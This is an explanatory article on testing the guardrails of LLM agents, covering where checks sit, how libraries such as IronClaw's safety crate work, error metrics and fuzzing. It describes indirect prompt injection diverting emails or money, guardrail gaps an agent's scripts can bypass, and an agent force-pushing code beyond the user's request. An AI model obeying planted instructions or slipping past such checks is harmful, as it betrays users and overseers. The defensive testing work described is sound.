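# Testing the Guardrails of LLM Agents: Fuzzing, Benchmarks and What They Show

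## What a guardrail does in an agent and what it means to verify one

An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, running in a loop with tools, so that the text it generates causes actions such as searching the web, making a payment or deleting a file. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into a model, tools and the instructions that govern its behaviour. A guardrail (some developers say "safety filter") is a component outside the model that inspects text or a proposed action and returns a verdict, such as allow or block. Developers add guardrails because agents read text written by strangers, some of it hostile. Because a guardrail is separate from the model, engineers can test it separately. How much such a test establishes depends partly on where the guardrail sits.

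### The agent loop and five places to check it

A user can ask an office assistant to read the latest email from a supplier, look up the contract and reply with the renewal date. The runtime, an ordinary program that connects the model to the outside world, passes this request to the model. The model generates a tool call, a short structured text naming a tool ("read email") and its arguments (the sender, the date). The runtime executes the call and adds the result, here the text of the email, to the model's input. The model then generates a call to search the files, another to send the reply, and a closing message to the user. A guardrail can be placed wherever text or an action passes from one party to another.

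A check on user input mostly looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, counts a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail returned "allow" and the model's response was harmful. A jailbreak that the guardrail misses may therefore cause no harm, because the model may still refuse.

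For an agent, tool results matter at least as much. The supplier's email comes from outside the company and might contain an instruction to send the contract to a different address. This is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions meant to redirect the agent are hidden in content it reads. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes an application that queries a database and emails a summary, where a malicious instruction inside a database result could divert the message to an unauthorised recipient. A check on user input would not catch this, because the user typed nothing wrong.

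A guardrail can also inspect each proposed tool call after the model generates it and before the runtime executes it. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes such rule-based checks, which receive the agent's current plan, the call and its arguments. These checks judge the action itself, for example whether sending this file to this address fits what the user asked for. A filter on the model's final output can catch a leaked password or an abusive sentence before the user reads it. A chatbot produces only that output, but the office assistant has already sent its reply to the supplier by the time the filter runs.

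A script that the agent runs can open an outgoing network connection without making a tool call for a guardrail to read. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) state the general rule in *guardscope* that a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it sits. Its position also determines what it can read. A gateway in front of the tools receives the full content of only the requests that pass through it, while monitoring in the operating system's kernel records nearly everything the agent's processes do, but not the content.

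Some gaps come from configuration rather than a weakness in the filter, so testing the filter alone would not reveal them. Microsoft documents four intervention points for agents on its Foundry platform: user input, tool call, tool response and output, with the two tool points still in preview. In one of its examples, the owner sets a violence check only on an agent's user input and output. That setting fully overrides the guardrail on the underlying model, so tool calls and tool responses go unscanned. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a similar limit. In a chain of agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer.

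### What goes in and what comes out

Kachuee and colleagues write a guardrail as a function:

G(e_t, e_<t, C, Π) → (y_t, m_t)

Here e_t is the current event (a user message, a tool call, a tool result), e_<t is the history before it, C holds the owner's rules for each agent, and Π is the policy for the whole application. y_t records whether the event breaks the policy, and m_t is the resulting decision. The guardrail can allow the event, "reflect" (return feedback so that the agent can correct course), "confirm" (pause until the user approves) or block. If several guardrails disagree, the most restrictive decision wins. Other developers use different sets of decisions. Microsoft's control specification for agents has allow, warn, deny and escalate. OpenAI's *Guardrails* documents a toolkit in which a tool guardrail can allow a call, replace it with a message or halt the run.

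Guardrails reach their verdicts in very different ways, which the notation does not show. Wang and colleagues sort them into rule-based, model-based and LLM-based designs. A pattern rule checks a string, or a tool's name and arguments, and returns match or no match, with the same result every time for the same input. It is fast and anyone can read it, but it covers only the cases its author thought to include. *AgentTrust* (2026) criticizes pattern rules for tool calls on this ground, since their coverage depends on the policy the user supplies.

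A trained classifier is a model fitted to labelled examples. It assigns a passage of text a category and usually a score or grade, and the developer chooses a threshold that turns this into a verdict. The filter described in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* grades text as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), and optional yes-or-no classifiers look for jailbreaks. Classifiers can handle phrasings that nobody listed in advance, but they still grade the phrasing. *AgentTrust* gives the example of a command that deletes every file on a machine. A general content classifier's verdict on the command will depend on the surrounding text, although the fact that matters, that nobody can undo the command, does not.

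A language model used as a judge takes in a policy in ordinary sentences, plus as much of the agent's history as the developer chooses to supply, and returns a verdict, sometimes with reasons. The choice of history matters a great deal. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has such a judge, and according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers strip out the agent's own prose, so that a persuasive rationalisation cannot sway the verdict. They strip out tool results too, since hostile text enters there, and leave those to a separate check that adds a warning to what the agent reads. This has a cost. If the agent tries to cancel a job by a number the user never gave, the judge has no means of telling whether the number came from a real query or from nowhere. (The boundary between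 classifier and judge is blurry in practice, because some classifiers are themselves small language models with extra training.)

### When the guardrail itself breaks

Guardrails crash and time out like other software. A system that lets traffic through when this happens is fail-open, and one that stops it is fail-closed. OpenAI's Python guardrails library fails open by default. OpenAI's *Quickstart* explains that if a guardrail cannot execute, for example because the configuration names an invalid model, the library returns the same value as for a clean input and the run continues. This setting is called "Fail-Safe", which a reader could easily take to mean the opposite. The strict alternative, "Fail-Secure", raises an error. Microsoft's hosted filter also fails open. If the filter is down or late, the request completes unfiltered with the usual success code. Only an error object inside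 the response shows that no check took place, so an application that never looks for that object will treat a missing check as a pass.

The argument for failing open is that the product keeps working when the filter is down. This seems reasonable for a chatbot that drafts birthday messages, but it is much harder to defend for an agent with permission to send or delete things. OpenAI advises that agents doing cybersecurity work fail closed if review times out or becomes unavailable.

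### Three separate questions

Someone who asks whether a guardrail works may want to know whether its code behaves as written on every input, whether its verdicts are right, or whether it makes the whole agent safer. These questions can have different answers even for a one-line filter. OpenAI's documentation includes a sample tool guardrail that rejects a call if its text contains "sk-", the characters that begin an OpenAI API key (a password for programs). If tested on ten million random strings, the filter will behave as written every time. But it will wrongly reject a note about a risk-averse investor, because "risk-averse" contains "sk-", and wrongly allow a database password that doesn't contain those characters. The filter is a teaching example, but longer rules can go wrong in the same way.

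Another sample in the same documentation seems to illustrate this by accident. A second model checks whether the user wants help with math homework, and the guardrail should stop the run if so. The condition in the code is reversed, so the guardrail triggers when the answer is "false"; the equivalent sample in *Guardrails and human review* triggers on "true". The reversed version can run without crashing and returns a well-formed verdict, so it would pass a test that looks only for crashes and malformed output, but a single labelled example would expose the mistake.

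Correct verdicts from a guardrail may not make an agent safer. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails run in parallel with the agent by default to save time, so the model may already have run tools when a guardrail triggers, and a correct block can't undo an action such as sending an email. Safety also depends on what the agent does after a block, since it may find a safer route or attempt the same thing by other means.

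Evidence about safety therefore has to come from whole runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares sessions in which users approved actions by hand with sessions in which the judge did so. Among sessions that the company's safety monitoring had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of the manual ones contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under the judge. These are the developer's own figures, and a model did the grading. The judge was also not yet the default, so the people who had turned it on may have differed from those who had not. Still, the comparison measures what agents did, which a score for the judge alone cannot do.

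### The oracle problem

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, describes every test as having four parts: an input, a program, an output, and an oracle that decides whether the output is correct. Its example is a function that returns "true" for leap years. Given 1900, the function returns "false". To know that this is correct, the tester needs a source for the rule that a year divisible by 100 is not a leap year unless it is also divisible by 400.

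Crashes are easy to detect automatically. A guardrail that crashes, hangs or returns something other than a verdict has failed, whatever the input was, so a tester can generate millions of inputs without reading any of them. Wrong verdicts are harder to detect. If the guardrail returns "allow" for a newly generated email, somebody has to read the email and decide whether "allow" was right. This difficulty is called the oracle problem. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) describes partial solutions, chiefly differential testing, which compares the outputs of several programs on the same input, and metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs on related inputs have the expected relationship.

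People who read the email may also disagree. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) attributes both the false alarms and the misses of guardrails to unclear security criteria. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the judge had recognised the dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. In one example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the agent force-pushed, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic says the request did not cover this. Reasonable colleagues might disagree, but the label in the test set records only the final decision.

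Code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute, does not help here. *Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) notes that it carries no information about the quality of the oracle. A test suite can execute every line of the "sk-" filter without including the case of the risk-averse investor.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Once people have labelled a set of inputs, each verdict falls into one of four cells. Suppose a guardrail checks 1,000 emails, of which 50 carry planted instructions:

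| | Guardrail flags the email | Guardrail allows the email |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (50) | 45 true positives | 5 false negatives |
| Harmless (950) | 19 false positives | 931 true negatives |

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the guardrail catches, here 45/50, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, 19/950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, 45/(45 + 19), or about 70%. Recall and the false positive rate each use only one row of the table, but precision uses both, so it drops when attacks become rarer even if the guardrail has not changed.

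Publications often report recall and the false positive rate in other forms. Anthropic reports a false-negative rate, which is one minus recall, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* reports specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. The quick first stage of Anthropic's judge blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks the actions the first stage flags, cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of real dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, in a test of only 52 such actions.

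The table also has columns for only two verdicts, "flag" and "allow". If a guardrail can also warn or ask for confirmation, the tester has to decide which of the two to count those responses as, and testers who decide differently will report different recall for the same guardrail.

### Evidence and proof

"Verification" here means gathering evidence by running the guardrail on many inputs and counting its failures. A mathematical proof, by contrast, shows that an exact statement holds for every input. There are more than 10^197 strings of 100 ordinary keyboard characters, so tests can cover only a negligible fraction of them.

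Proof is possible for some guardrails. Toyoda and colleagues cite AgentFlow, a policy language whose verifier turns a policy's constraints into logical formulas and checks them with a solver. This works for a rule such as "send no email to an address outside this list". It doesn't work for judging whether an email is trying to manipulate the assistant, because manipulation has no agreed formal definition. For classifiers and judges, the evidence on whether verdicts are right therefore comes from tests. Even a proved rule applies only to the actions that reach it, and a script that opens its own network connection may bypass it.

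## How guardrails are packaged as separate components

An engineer can test a guardrail separately only if it runs without the agent around it. Developers ship such guardrails as code libraries, downloadable classifier models, hosted services, and programs that sit between an agent and its tools. For example, the guardrail in IronClaw, an open-source personal assistant from NEAR AI, began as part of the agent, and the developers later moved it out.

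### From agent module to library

NEAR AI writes IronClaw in Rust, where a library is called a "crate". IronClaw's *Changelog* (2026) lists "extract safety module into ironclaw_safety crate" under version 0.19.0 of 17 March 2026, but gives no reason. A week earlier, the developers had made the code that calls language models self-contained so that they could extract it too, and in April they moved the web interface into its own crate. They therefore probably separated the safety module as part of a general effort to break up a large program, with easier testing as a side effect.

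The rest of the agent needed little change. In version 0.22.0, IronClaw's internal safety module contains only a comment and one line that re-exports everything in the crate, so the agent's other code can keep using the old names. The crate also has its own version number. NEAR AI's release page *github nearai/ironclaw v0.18.0* (2026) lists ironclaw_safety 0.2.2 alongside version 0.27.0 of the agent.

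This arrangement may already be out of date. In July 2026 NEAR AI announced a ground-up rebuild of the agent and stopped publishing the old one. ironclaw_safety does not appear in the release notes, NEAR AI's *github nearai/ironclaw ironclaw-v1.0.0-rc.1* (2026). The design is still a good example because the library is small and several other assistants have something similar.

### The path of an email through ironclaw_safety

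According to the IronClaw documentation hosted on Mintlify, an email that IronClaw fetches passes through four stages before it reaches the model: validator, policy, sanitizer and wrapper, in that order.

The validator checks only the form of the text. It rejects an email that is empty, exceeds a length limit, or contains null bytes (characters with the value zero, which some programs treat as the end of a text) or a string the developer has forbidden. If more than 90% of the email is whitespace, or one character repeats more than 20 times in a row, the validator logs a warning but lets the email through. Tool output also has a length limit, 100,000 by default, but the library shortens overlong output instead of rejecting it, so the correct result for an overlong text depends on which function a test calls.

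The policy stage compares the email with a list of regular expressions, which are patterns such as "three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen, four digits" for an American Social Security number. Each rule has a severity and an action: warn, block, flag for human review, or sanitize. Three of the seven built-in rules are blocking rules, which look for sensitive system files, private cryptographic keys and dangerous shell commands. Another three only warn about commands that delete database records, ten or more links in one message, and unbroken strings of 500 characters or more. The last rule looks for functions that decode hidden code and sends the text to be sanitized.

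These rules will sometimes block legitimate email. For example, an email from the IT department explaining where a server keeps its list of accounts can be blocked before it reaches the model because it names a sensitive file. According to the documentation, code samples and technical writing can also cause false positives. The documentation is inconsistent about database commands. The list of rules gives the action as "warn", but a diagram and a worked example on the same page show the policy blocking them. If a test email containing such a command gets through with a warning, the tester can't tell from the documentation whether the guardrail worked as intended.

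The sanitizer runs if the injection check is on, which is the default, or if a policy rule requires it. It removes known markers of prompt injection, escapes characters that have a special meaning in markup, strips terminal control codes and collapses repeated spaces. It returns the cleaned text, a flag called `was_modified`, and a list of warnings, each with a pattern's name, severity and position in the text. The calling program decides whether to use the cleaned text or discard the email, because the sanitizer does not return "block".

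Finally, the wrapper surrounds the text with a notice to the model. For an email, the notice names the source, labels it untrusted and tells the model not to treat anything inside as an instruction. For a tool result, the library uses a pair of tags with the tool's name. In version 0.22.0 the developers began escaping the text inside these tags, so that the model could not mistake part of the result for the tags. They also removed a label reading `sanitized="true"`, which they called "misleading" in the changelog without explaining why, probably because a model could take the label to mean that the text was safe when it showed only that a pattern filter had run.

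The notice includes an instruction not to use tools mentioned in the email "unless appropriate for the user's actual request". Only the model can judge this, because the wrapper function receives the email and the name of its source but not the user's request. A test of the library can confirm that the notice appears around every email, but not that the model follows it. According to the documentation, the wrapper relies on the model to respect the boundary.

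A fifth part, the leak detector, is separate from this sequence. It scans text for passwords, API keys and similar secrets. If it finds one in a user's message, the agent rejects the message before it reaches the model and explains why. It also scans tool output before the model receives it. The injection defences do not apply to the user's messages, because IronClaw treats the user's instructions as trusted. If a tester feeds jailbreak prompts to the sanitizer and reports how many it caught, the result will measure a use the developers did not design it for.

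### The same parts in another order

ZeptoClaw, another Rust assistant, has a similar set of parts, but its code (version 0.8.2) runs them in a different order. It first cuts overlong text, then validates it, looks for leaked secrets, applies policy rules and finally checks for prompt injection. The order affects the verdict. One of the developers' tests submits a text containing both a private key and an injection phrase, and checks that the leak detector blocks it. If the injection check ran first and its result went straight to the model, the model would receive the key.

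The function that runs the sequence takes a piece of text and returns a record with the resulting text, any warnings, and flags for "modified" and "blocked". When the leak detector or a policy rule blocks a text, the record contains an empty string, so a calling program that doesn't check the "blocked" flag will pass on nothing. When validation fails, the flag is set but the record still contains the original text, so the same program will pass on the rejected text.

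The "modified" flag can also be wrong. If a policy rule has the action "sanitize", the code sets the flag and adds a warning but doesn't change the text. The injection check runs next and may change the text, but if a developer has switched that check off, unchanged text is recorded as modified. A tester can catch this without knowing anything about prompt injection by comparing input and output whenever the flag is set.

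### A library without the agent's core, and one with a stated scope

A guardrail library is only really separate if it can compile without the rest of the agent. *Crate aa_security* describes one such library in Agent Assembly, a system for controlling what agents do. The library, aa-security, is a "leaf crate", meaning that the system's core depends on it but not the reverse. It contains a credential scanner, the code that redacts credentials, and the policy format that the whole system uses, including the gateway and the part that works with the operating system's kernel.

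An outsider can therefore compile and test the scanner without building anything else. Any fix or mistake in the shared policy format affects every layer that uses it. Tests of the format do not show that the gateway and the kernel enforce a policy in the same way. The crate has more than one compiler for converting policies into a form that a layer can apply, and each could introduce its own errors.

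shell-sanitize, a Rust library for checking the arguments of shell commands, is unusually clear about its limits. shell-sanitize's *Crate shell_sanitize* divides the output of AI agents into three kinds. If an agent makes a structured tool call, such as "read" with a file path, the library can check the path, and its authors rate its usefulness here as high. For a single command with arguments, the caller must first split the command into pieces, and they rate it as medium. Free-form command strings are out of scope. Pipes and redirects are a normal part of such strings, so a filter strict enough to stop abuse would break ordinary commands. For those the authors recommend a sandbox, which restricts what a command can do once it runs.

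This makes the library much easier to test. Letting through a path that leads outside the permitted folder counts as a failure, but being unable to judge a long script does not. Most guardrails don't specify which misses count as failures, so testers have to decide for themselves. The library also never repairs its input. It either returns the text unchanged or rejects it with an error, because its developers consider escaping fragile. The correct form depends on the shell, and a program can escape the same text twice by accident. IronClaw's sanitizer does alter text, so a tester has to work out whether the result is still dangerous and whether it still means what the sender meant.

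shell-sanitize also addresses a problem on the caller's side. Text that has passed every rule comes back as a special type, `Sanitized`, which a program can obtain in no other way. If a developer writes a "delete file" function that accepts only this type, a programmer who forgets the check will find that the program doesn't compile.

### Models, services and separate programs

A downloadable classifier uses a model's weights for detection instead of a list of rules. Examples are Llama Guard 4 from Meta, Granite Guardian from IBM, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba and gpt-oss-safeguard from OpenAI. The tester supplies text and receives a label, so the interface is about as simple as a library's. But the label also depends on the prompt template around the text. For gpt-oss-safeguard, it depends on the developer's written policy too, so two teams that use the same weights with different policies are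 testing different guardrails.

Other products are libraries that combine several checks and can call a model for some of them, such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, Meta's LlamaFirewall and the OpenAI toolkit mentioned earlier. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* documents the program included in that toolkit for testing it. The tester provides a configuration and a file of examples, each with the expected answer for every guardrail, and the program calculates precision and recall. It can also compare the same guardrail on several underlying models, including models on the tester's own computer. Because verdicts can depend on the model as well as the library version, anyone who publishes a result needs to name both.

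Some guardrail libraries depend partly on hosted services. hanzo-guard detects personal data and injection attempts itself but leaves the classification of harmful content to an external service, so an offline test covers only part of the product. Outsiders can test a fully hosted filter such as Microsoft's by sending it as many examples as their budget allows and counting the errors, but they cannot read its code. They also cannot repeat the test after an update unless the provider keeps the old version available.

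Vallum is a separate program that sits between a coding agent and the terminal. It stops dangerous commands or asks the user about them, and it removes secrets from the output before the model receives it. It works with any agent that runs shell commands, so a tester can try one build with several agents. However, its description mentions checks on built-in tools for reading and editing files only for Claude Code, so another agent's file edits might bypass Vallum.

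| Form | What goes in and out | What it needs | What an outsider can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule library (ironclaw_safety, aa-security, shell-sanitize) | Text in; text, flags or an error out | A compiler | All of its code, on a fixed version |
| Library that calls models (OpenAI's toolkit, hanzo-guard) | Text or a conversation in; one result per check out | A configuration and a model or service | Its local code; its verdicts with one named model |
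| Downloadable classifier (Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard) | Text in; a label out | Weights and hardware to run them | Its verdicts, with fixed weights and a fixed template |
| Hosted service (Microsoft's filter) | A network request in; grades out | An account | Its verdicts on the day of the test |
| Separate program (Vallum) | Commands and their output in; a decision and cleaned output out | An agent, or a script that imitates one | The program, and what goes around it under a given agent |

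A gateway in front of an agent's tools also belongs with the separate programs, and it is tied to no particular agent.

### What a tester gains and loses

Testing ironclaw_safety doesn't require an email account, a language model or payments to a model provider. An engineer can call the sanitizer from a few lines of code, save any input that causes a failure, and run it again after fixing the bug. Failures in a whole agent are harder to reproduce because the model may generate a different tool call on the second attempt.

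A guardrail packaged as a separate component can lack the context it needs to judge an action. In a test case from OpenAI's documentation for its injection check, the user asks for the weather in Tokyo, and the agent calls a weather tool but also a tool that wires 100,000 (in an unstated currency) to somebody. The guardrail should trigger. Companies wire such sums every day, so the transfer is suspicious only because the user asked about the weather. OpenAI therefore includes the conversation in the test case. A guardrail that receives one text at a time, as ZeptoClaw's scan does, can't make this judgement however good its patterns are.

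Supplying the conversation solves only part of the problem, because the test's author has to fix the agent's earlier steps in advance and can include only the ones they think of. A real agent may spread a harmful task over a dozen tool calls that each look ordinary, or reach the same point by a route that nobody included.

Tests of the library also leave out the caller's settings. IronClaw's documentation shows how to turn off the injection check for trusted environments, so results for the default settings do not apply to installations where it is off. ZeptoClaw's scan function ignores the `enabled` setting because, according to a comment in the code, the caller is responsible for checking it. The caller can also suppress individual policy rules for a single scan.

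The caller may fail to use the guardrail at all. Two weeks after the split, IronClaw's developers released a fix described as "sanitize tool error results before llm injection" ("injection" here means adding text to the model's input). The wording suggests that error messages from failed tools had been reaching the model without passing through the sanitizer. These messages can contain outside text, such as text from a web server. No test of ironclaw_safety could have revealed this gap, because the sanitizer would have worked correctly if the agent had called it.

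Another fix from the same month has the changelog entry "preserve polling after secret-blocked updates". Apparently, when the leak detector correctly blocked a Telegram message that contained a secret, the assistant could stop fetching new messages and so stop answering the user.

NEAR AI's rebuild of IronClaw might reduce problems of this sort. *Introducing IronClaw 1.0* (2026) lists "safety enforced in one place rather than copied into every path" among the reasons for the rebuild, and describes a single checkpoint through which every action passes. If that is accurate, developers no longer have to remember a separate call for each tool and channel. However, the source is a launch announcement, and it reports measurements only of how well the agent completes tasks. Checking the claim would require running the agent and attempting the same forbidden action through the command line, the web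 interface, Slack and Telegram.

### Copied detection code

A developer who wants a leak detector can add someone else's library or copy the code. Copying is fairly common among assistants with names ending in "Claw", and it is sometimes documented. RustyClaw's *Module security* credits IronClaw for its input validation patterns. It also names IronClaw as the inspiration for its leak detector's scanning of outgoing web requests and use of the Aho-Corasick algorithm, which searches a text for many fixed strings in one pass.

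RustyClaw's code was in turn reused in a third assistant, ZeroClaw. The note "Contributed from RustyClaw" appears in ZeroClaw Labs' *Module leak_detector* and in a commit titled *feat(security): Add prompt injection defense and leak detection (#1433)*, which added a leak detector and a prompt injection filter. These notes do not establish that any IronClaw code reached ZeroClaw, since the contributed parts may have been original to RustyClaw. The origin of ZeptoClaw's code is even less clear. ZeptoClaw shares with IronClaw a rule called `system_file_access`, a length limit of 100,000 and the names of two settings, but the file that contains its main scan function has no attribution. It seems likely that one project copied from the other, but the similarities do not prove it.

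Copying an algorithm such as Aho-Corasick, which aa-security also uses, is mostly harmless because it finds whatever strings it is given. The risk comes from copying the list of strings. If the original author left out the format of some company's API keys, every copy will miss those keys until somebody adds the format.

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. Together they miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they use the same pattern list, because they then miss the same attacks. Similarly, if four assistants pass the same test but all run the same patterns, their results may amount to only one piece of evidence.

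Copied guardrail code also misses later fixes. In April 2026, IronClaw's developers added new credential patterns and a list of sensitive file paths. An agent that depends on ironclaw_safety can get additions like these by updating the library, but an agent whose developers copied the code in March will not have them until one of those developers notices the change and copies it again.

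## Fuzz testing the guardrail's code

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, lets an engineer test a guardrail that is a separate library on far more text than anyone could write by hand. A fuzzer generates or alters inputs, runs the library on each one and checks the run against a stated rule, often just that the library never crashes. Fuzzing is therefore good at showing whether a guardrail's code behaves as specified, but much weaker at showing whether its verdicts are right.

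### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

The first fuzzers, in the early 1990s, fed programs random data and waited for a crash. Random data rarely reaches code deep in a program. *harness-writing*, a guide from the software security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a function that checks its input one letter at a time and crashes only if the input begins with "abc". A fuzzer that picks every byte at random has one chance in 256³, or about 17 million, of getting all three letters right.

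Coverage-guided fuzzers do much better because they measure how far each input got. Crump, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CrabSandwich*, describe this as the leading technique for finding vulnerabilities in modern code. The compiler first adds instrumentation, small counters that record which branches of the program each run takes. The fuzzer then works as follows:

1. It starts from a collection of inputs, the corpus. The engineer usually supplies a few seeds, which for a leak detector might be ordinary emails and some emails with fake API keys.
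2. It picks an input from the corpus and mutates it, for example by flipping a bit, deleting a passage or combining two inputs.
3. It runs the program on the result and reads the counters.
4. If the run reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the new input to the corpus.
5. If the program crashed, ran out of memory or exceeded a time limit, the fuzzer saves the input to a file so that the engineer can replay the failure.

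In the "abc" example, an input that begins with "a" reaches the second check, so the fuzzer keeps it. It then only has to find the "b", which takes a few hundred attempts at the right byte instead of millions.

Results also depend on the fuzzer. The usual tool for Rust, cargo-fuzz, relies on an older fuzzer called LibFuzzer. Crump and colleagues replaced LibFuzzer with their own engine, compared the two on three programs, and found two bugs in a PDF library that LibFuzzer had missed. The experiment was small, but it is a reason to ask which fuzzer ran, and for how long, when a developer reports that fuzzing found nothing. Estimating what the fuzzer failed to reach requires separate methods.

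### The harness

A fuzzer produces bytes, but a guardrail takes text, a conversation or a tool call as input. A harness is a small program that converts the bytes into that input and calls the code under test. Crump and colleagues give an example for a Rust library that parses web addresses. If the bytes form valid text, the harness passes the text to the parser and ignores the result. It contains no assertions, so only a crash, a hang or exhausted memory counts as a failure. A guardrail harness written the same way would not detect a wrong verdict.

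Trail of Bits recommends that a harness run hundreds or thousands of times a second, avoid the network, and behave identically on the same input. If the code keeps state between runs, the harness should reset it. Otherwise, a crash may depend on earlier inputs, and the engineer cannot reproduce it.

These rules suit a pattern library but exclude a guardrail that sends each text to a hosted model, because the model is slow and may not return the same answer twice. An engineer can still fuzz the code around the model by substituting a stub that returns whatever reply the fuzzer generates, such as a score outside the permitted range, half a sentence or nothing. The harness can then check that the guardrail fails open or closed as its settings require. This test would be worthwhile for any library that parses a judge's answer.

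The harness also needs a way to call the code. Trail of Bits' *cargo-fuzz* notes that the tool works best with a library crate. A finished application is a binary, and another program can start it but cannot call its internal functions. According to its documentation, the Rust program Axond ships as a binary, so a fuzz harness has no library to link against. The developers therefore added a second build target that compiles the same source files as a library, but only when a setting named "fuzzing" is on. In an ordinary build the library is empty, so the extra entry points stay out of the published product.

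Axond's entry points read no files or environment variables and use only synthetic secrets. They return simple outcomes, so the harness can assert that the parsers reject bad input with a recoverable error rather than a panic. A panic is Rust's response to a condition the code cannot handle, and it stops the current task and sometimes the whole program. IronClaw's developers removed the same obstacle by moving the safety module into its own crate, whether or not they had fuzzing in mind.

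Rust's compiler prevents most of the memory errors that fuzzers are known for finding in C and C++. In a guardrail written in ordinary Rust, a fuzzer will mostly find panics, hangs and broken assertions, so the results depend heavily on which assertions the engineer writes.

### Invariants for a filter that redacts secrets

An invariant is a property that must hold for every input, which makes it a convenient oracle: nobody has to read the input to check it. Suppose a filter F takes a text x and returns three things:

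F(x) = (y, v, P)

Here y is the redacted text, v is the verdict, and P lists the start and end position of each secret that the filter found in x. A harness can check five invariants:

1. F returns a result or an ordinary error for every string of bytes, including strings that are not valid text.
2. No detected secret remains in the output. For each pair (a, b) in P, the characters of x from a to b do not appear in y.
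3. A second pass changes nothing, so F(y) returns y as its text.
4. A second run on x returns the same verdict v.
5. Every position in P falls on a boundary between two characters of x.

The third invariant can fail even when the second holds. If the filter deletes a secret, the text on either side joins together and may form a new match. Developers can avoid this by replacing the secret with a marker, but the marker must not match a rule itself. A filter that writes "API_KEY removed" and also has a rule for "API_KEY" will alter its own output on the second pass. The fourth can fail if two rules match the same passage and the program applies them in an order that varies between runs.

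ZeptoClaw's flags suggest two more invariants. The "modified" flag should be set exactly when the text has changed, and the output should be empty whenever "blocked" is set. Fuzzing with a check for the empty output would soon show that ZeptoClaw returns the original text when validation fails.

A filter that does nothing passes all five of the original invariants. It returns x unchanged, always allows it and reports no secrets, so it never crashes, leaves no *detected* secret behind and gives the same result every time. To catch such a filter, the harness needs input that is known to contain a secret. It can generate random text, insert a fake key in a known format with a space on each side, and assert that the key is missing from the output. This avoids the oracle problem because the harness inserted the key, but it only tests formats that the engineer thought of, so the test will still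 pass if some company's key format is missing from both the pattern list and the harness.

### Shortening a text in the middle of a character

The usual encoding for text, UTF-8, stores an English letter in one byte, "é" in two and an emoji in four or more. Code that counts bytes as if they were characters works on English test data and fails elsewhere. A filter that limits the length of a tool's output might contain this function:

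```
function shorten(text, limit):
    if byte_length(text) <= limit:
        return text
    return text[0 .. limit]        # the first `limit` bytes
```

The word "café" has four letters but takes five bytes, because "é" occupies the fourth and fifth. With a limit of 4, the slice ends halfway through the "é". Rust panics at this point, while some other languages return a damaged character. The repair is to step back to the nearest boundary:

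```
    end = limit
    while end is inside a character:
        end = end - 1
    return text[0 .. end]
```

The result is now "caf". A harness for this function can assert more than the absence of a panic:

```
harness(bytes):
    text = decode(bytes), or stop if they are not valid text
    for limit in 0 .. 16:
        short = shorten(text, limit)
        assert byte_length(short) <= limit
        assert text begins with short
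        if byte_length(text) > limit:
            assert limit - byte_length(short) <= 3
```

The last assertion catches a "repair" that returns an empty string every time. A UTF-8 character takes at most four bytes, so stepping back should never lose more than three. The small limits matter too. If the harness used a realistic limit such as 100,000 bytes, the fuzzer would have to build a text longer than that before the faulty line ran at all. (Very large inputs raise questions of speed as well, which need their own tests.)

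Mistakes of this kind are common. IronClaw's changelog has five entries about them in seven weeks. In March 2026 the developers fixed unsafe truncation in the code that captures logs, then in a function that emits messages. At the end of the month they fixed panics in "byte-index string truncation" and in a function that finds line boundaries, and in April they fixed more UTF-8 panics in the command-line and setup code. The changelog does not list any of these bugs as being in ironclaw_safety or as found by fuzzing.

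The developers had tried to prevent panics by other means. Version 0.19.0 introduced a rule against `.unwrap()`, `.expect()` and `assert!()` in production code, three common ways for a Rust program to panic. But a check for those calls would miss a slice such as `text[0 .. limit]`, which can also panic. Two of the UTF-8 fixes came two weeks after the rule.

### Fuzz targets in IronClaw and another Rust agent

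Nothing confirms that ironclaw_safety has any fuzz targets (a harness and the code it tests), so there are no inputs, assertions or resulting bugs to list. IronClaw's changelog for versions 0.7.0 to 0.26.0 mentions none, though it does mention speed benchmarks for the safety code, which the developers later moved into the crate. Changelogs often leave out test code, so this is only weak evidence that the targets don't exist.

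The developers of another Rust agent did document their fuzzing. A commit titled *ci: add fuzz testing workflow and harnesses (#629)* adds two harnesses, one for parsing the configuration file and one for parsing the parameters of tool calls. Each runs for 300 seconds once a week, and the workflow keeps any crashing inputs for 30 days. The developers were concerned that malformed input could cause "panics, memory issues, or unexpected behavior". Both harnesses test parsers, and neither tests whether the agent detects anything harmful. Trail of Bits advises starting with parsers because they have many bugs and are easy to call.

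### Differential testing

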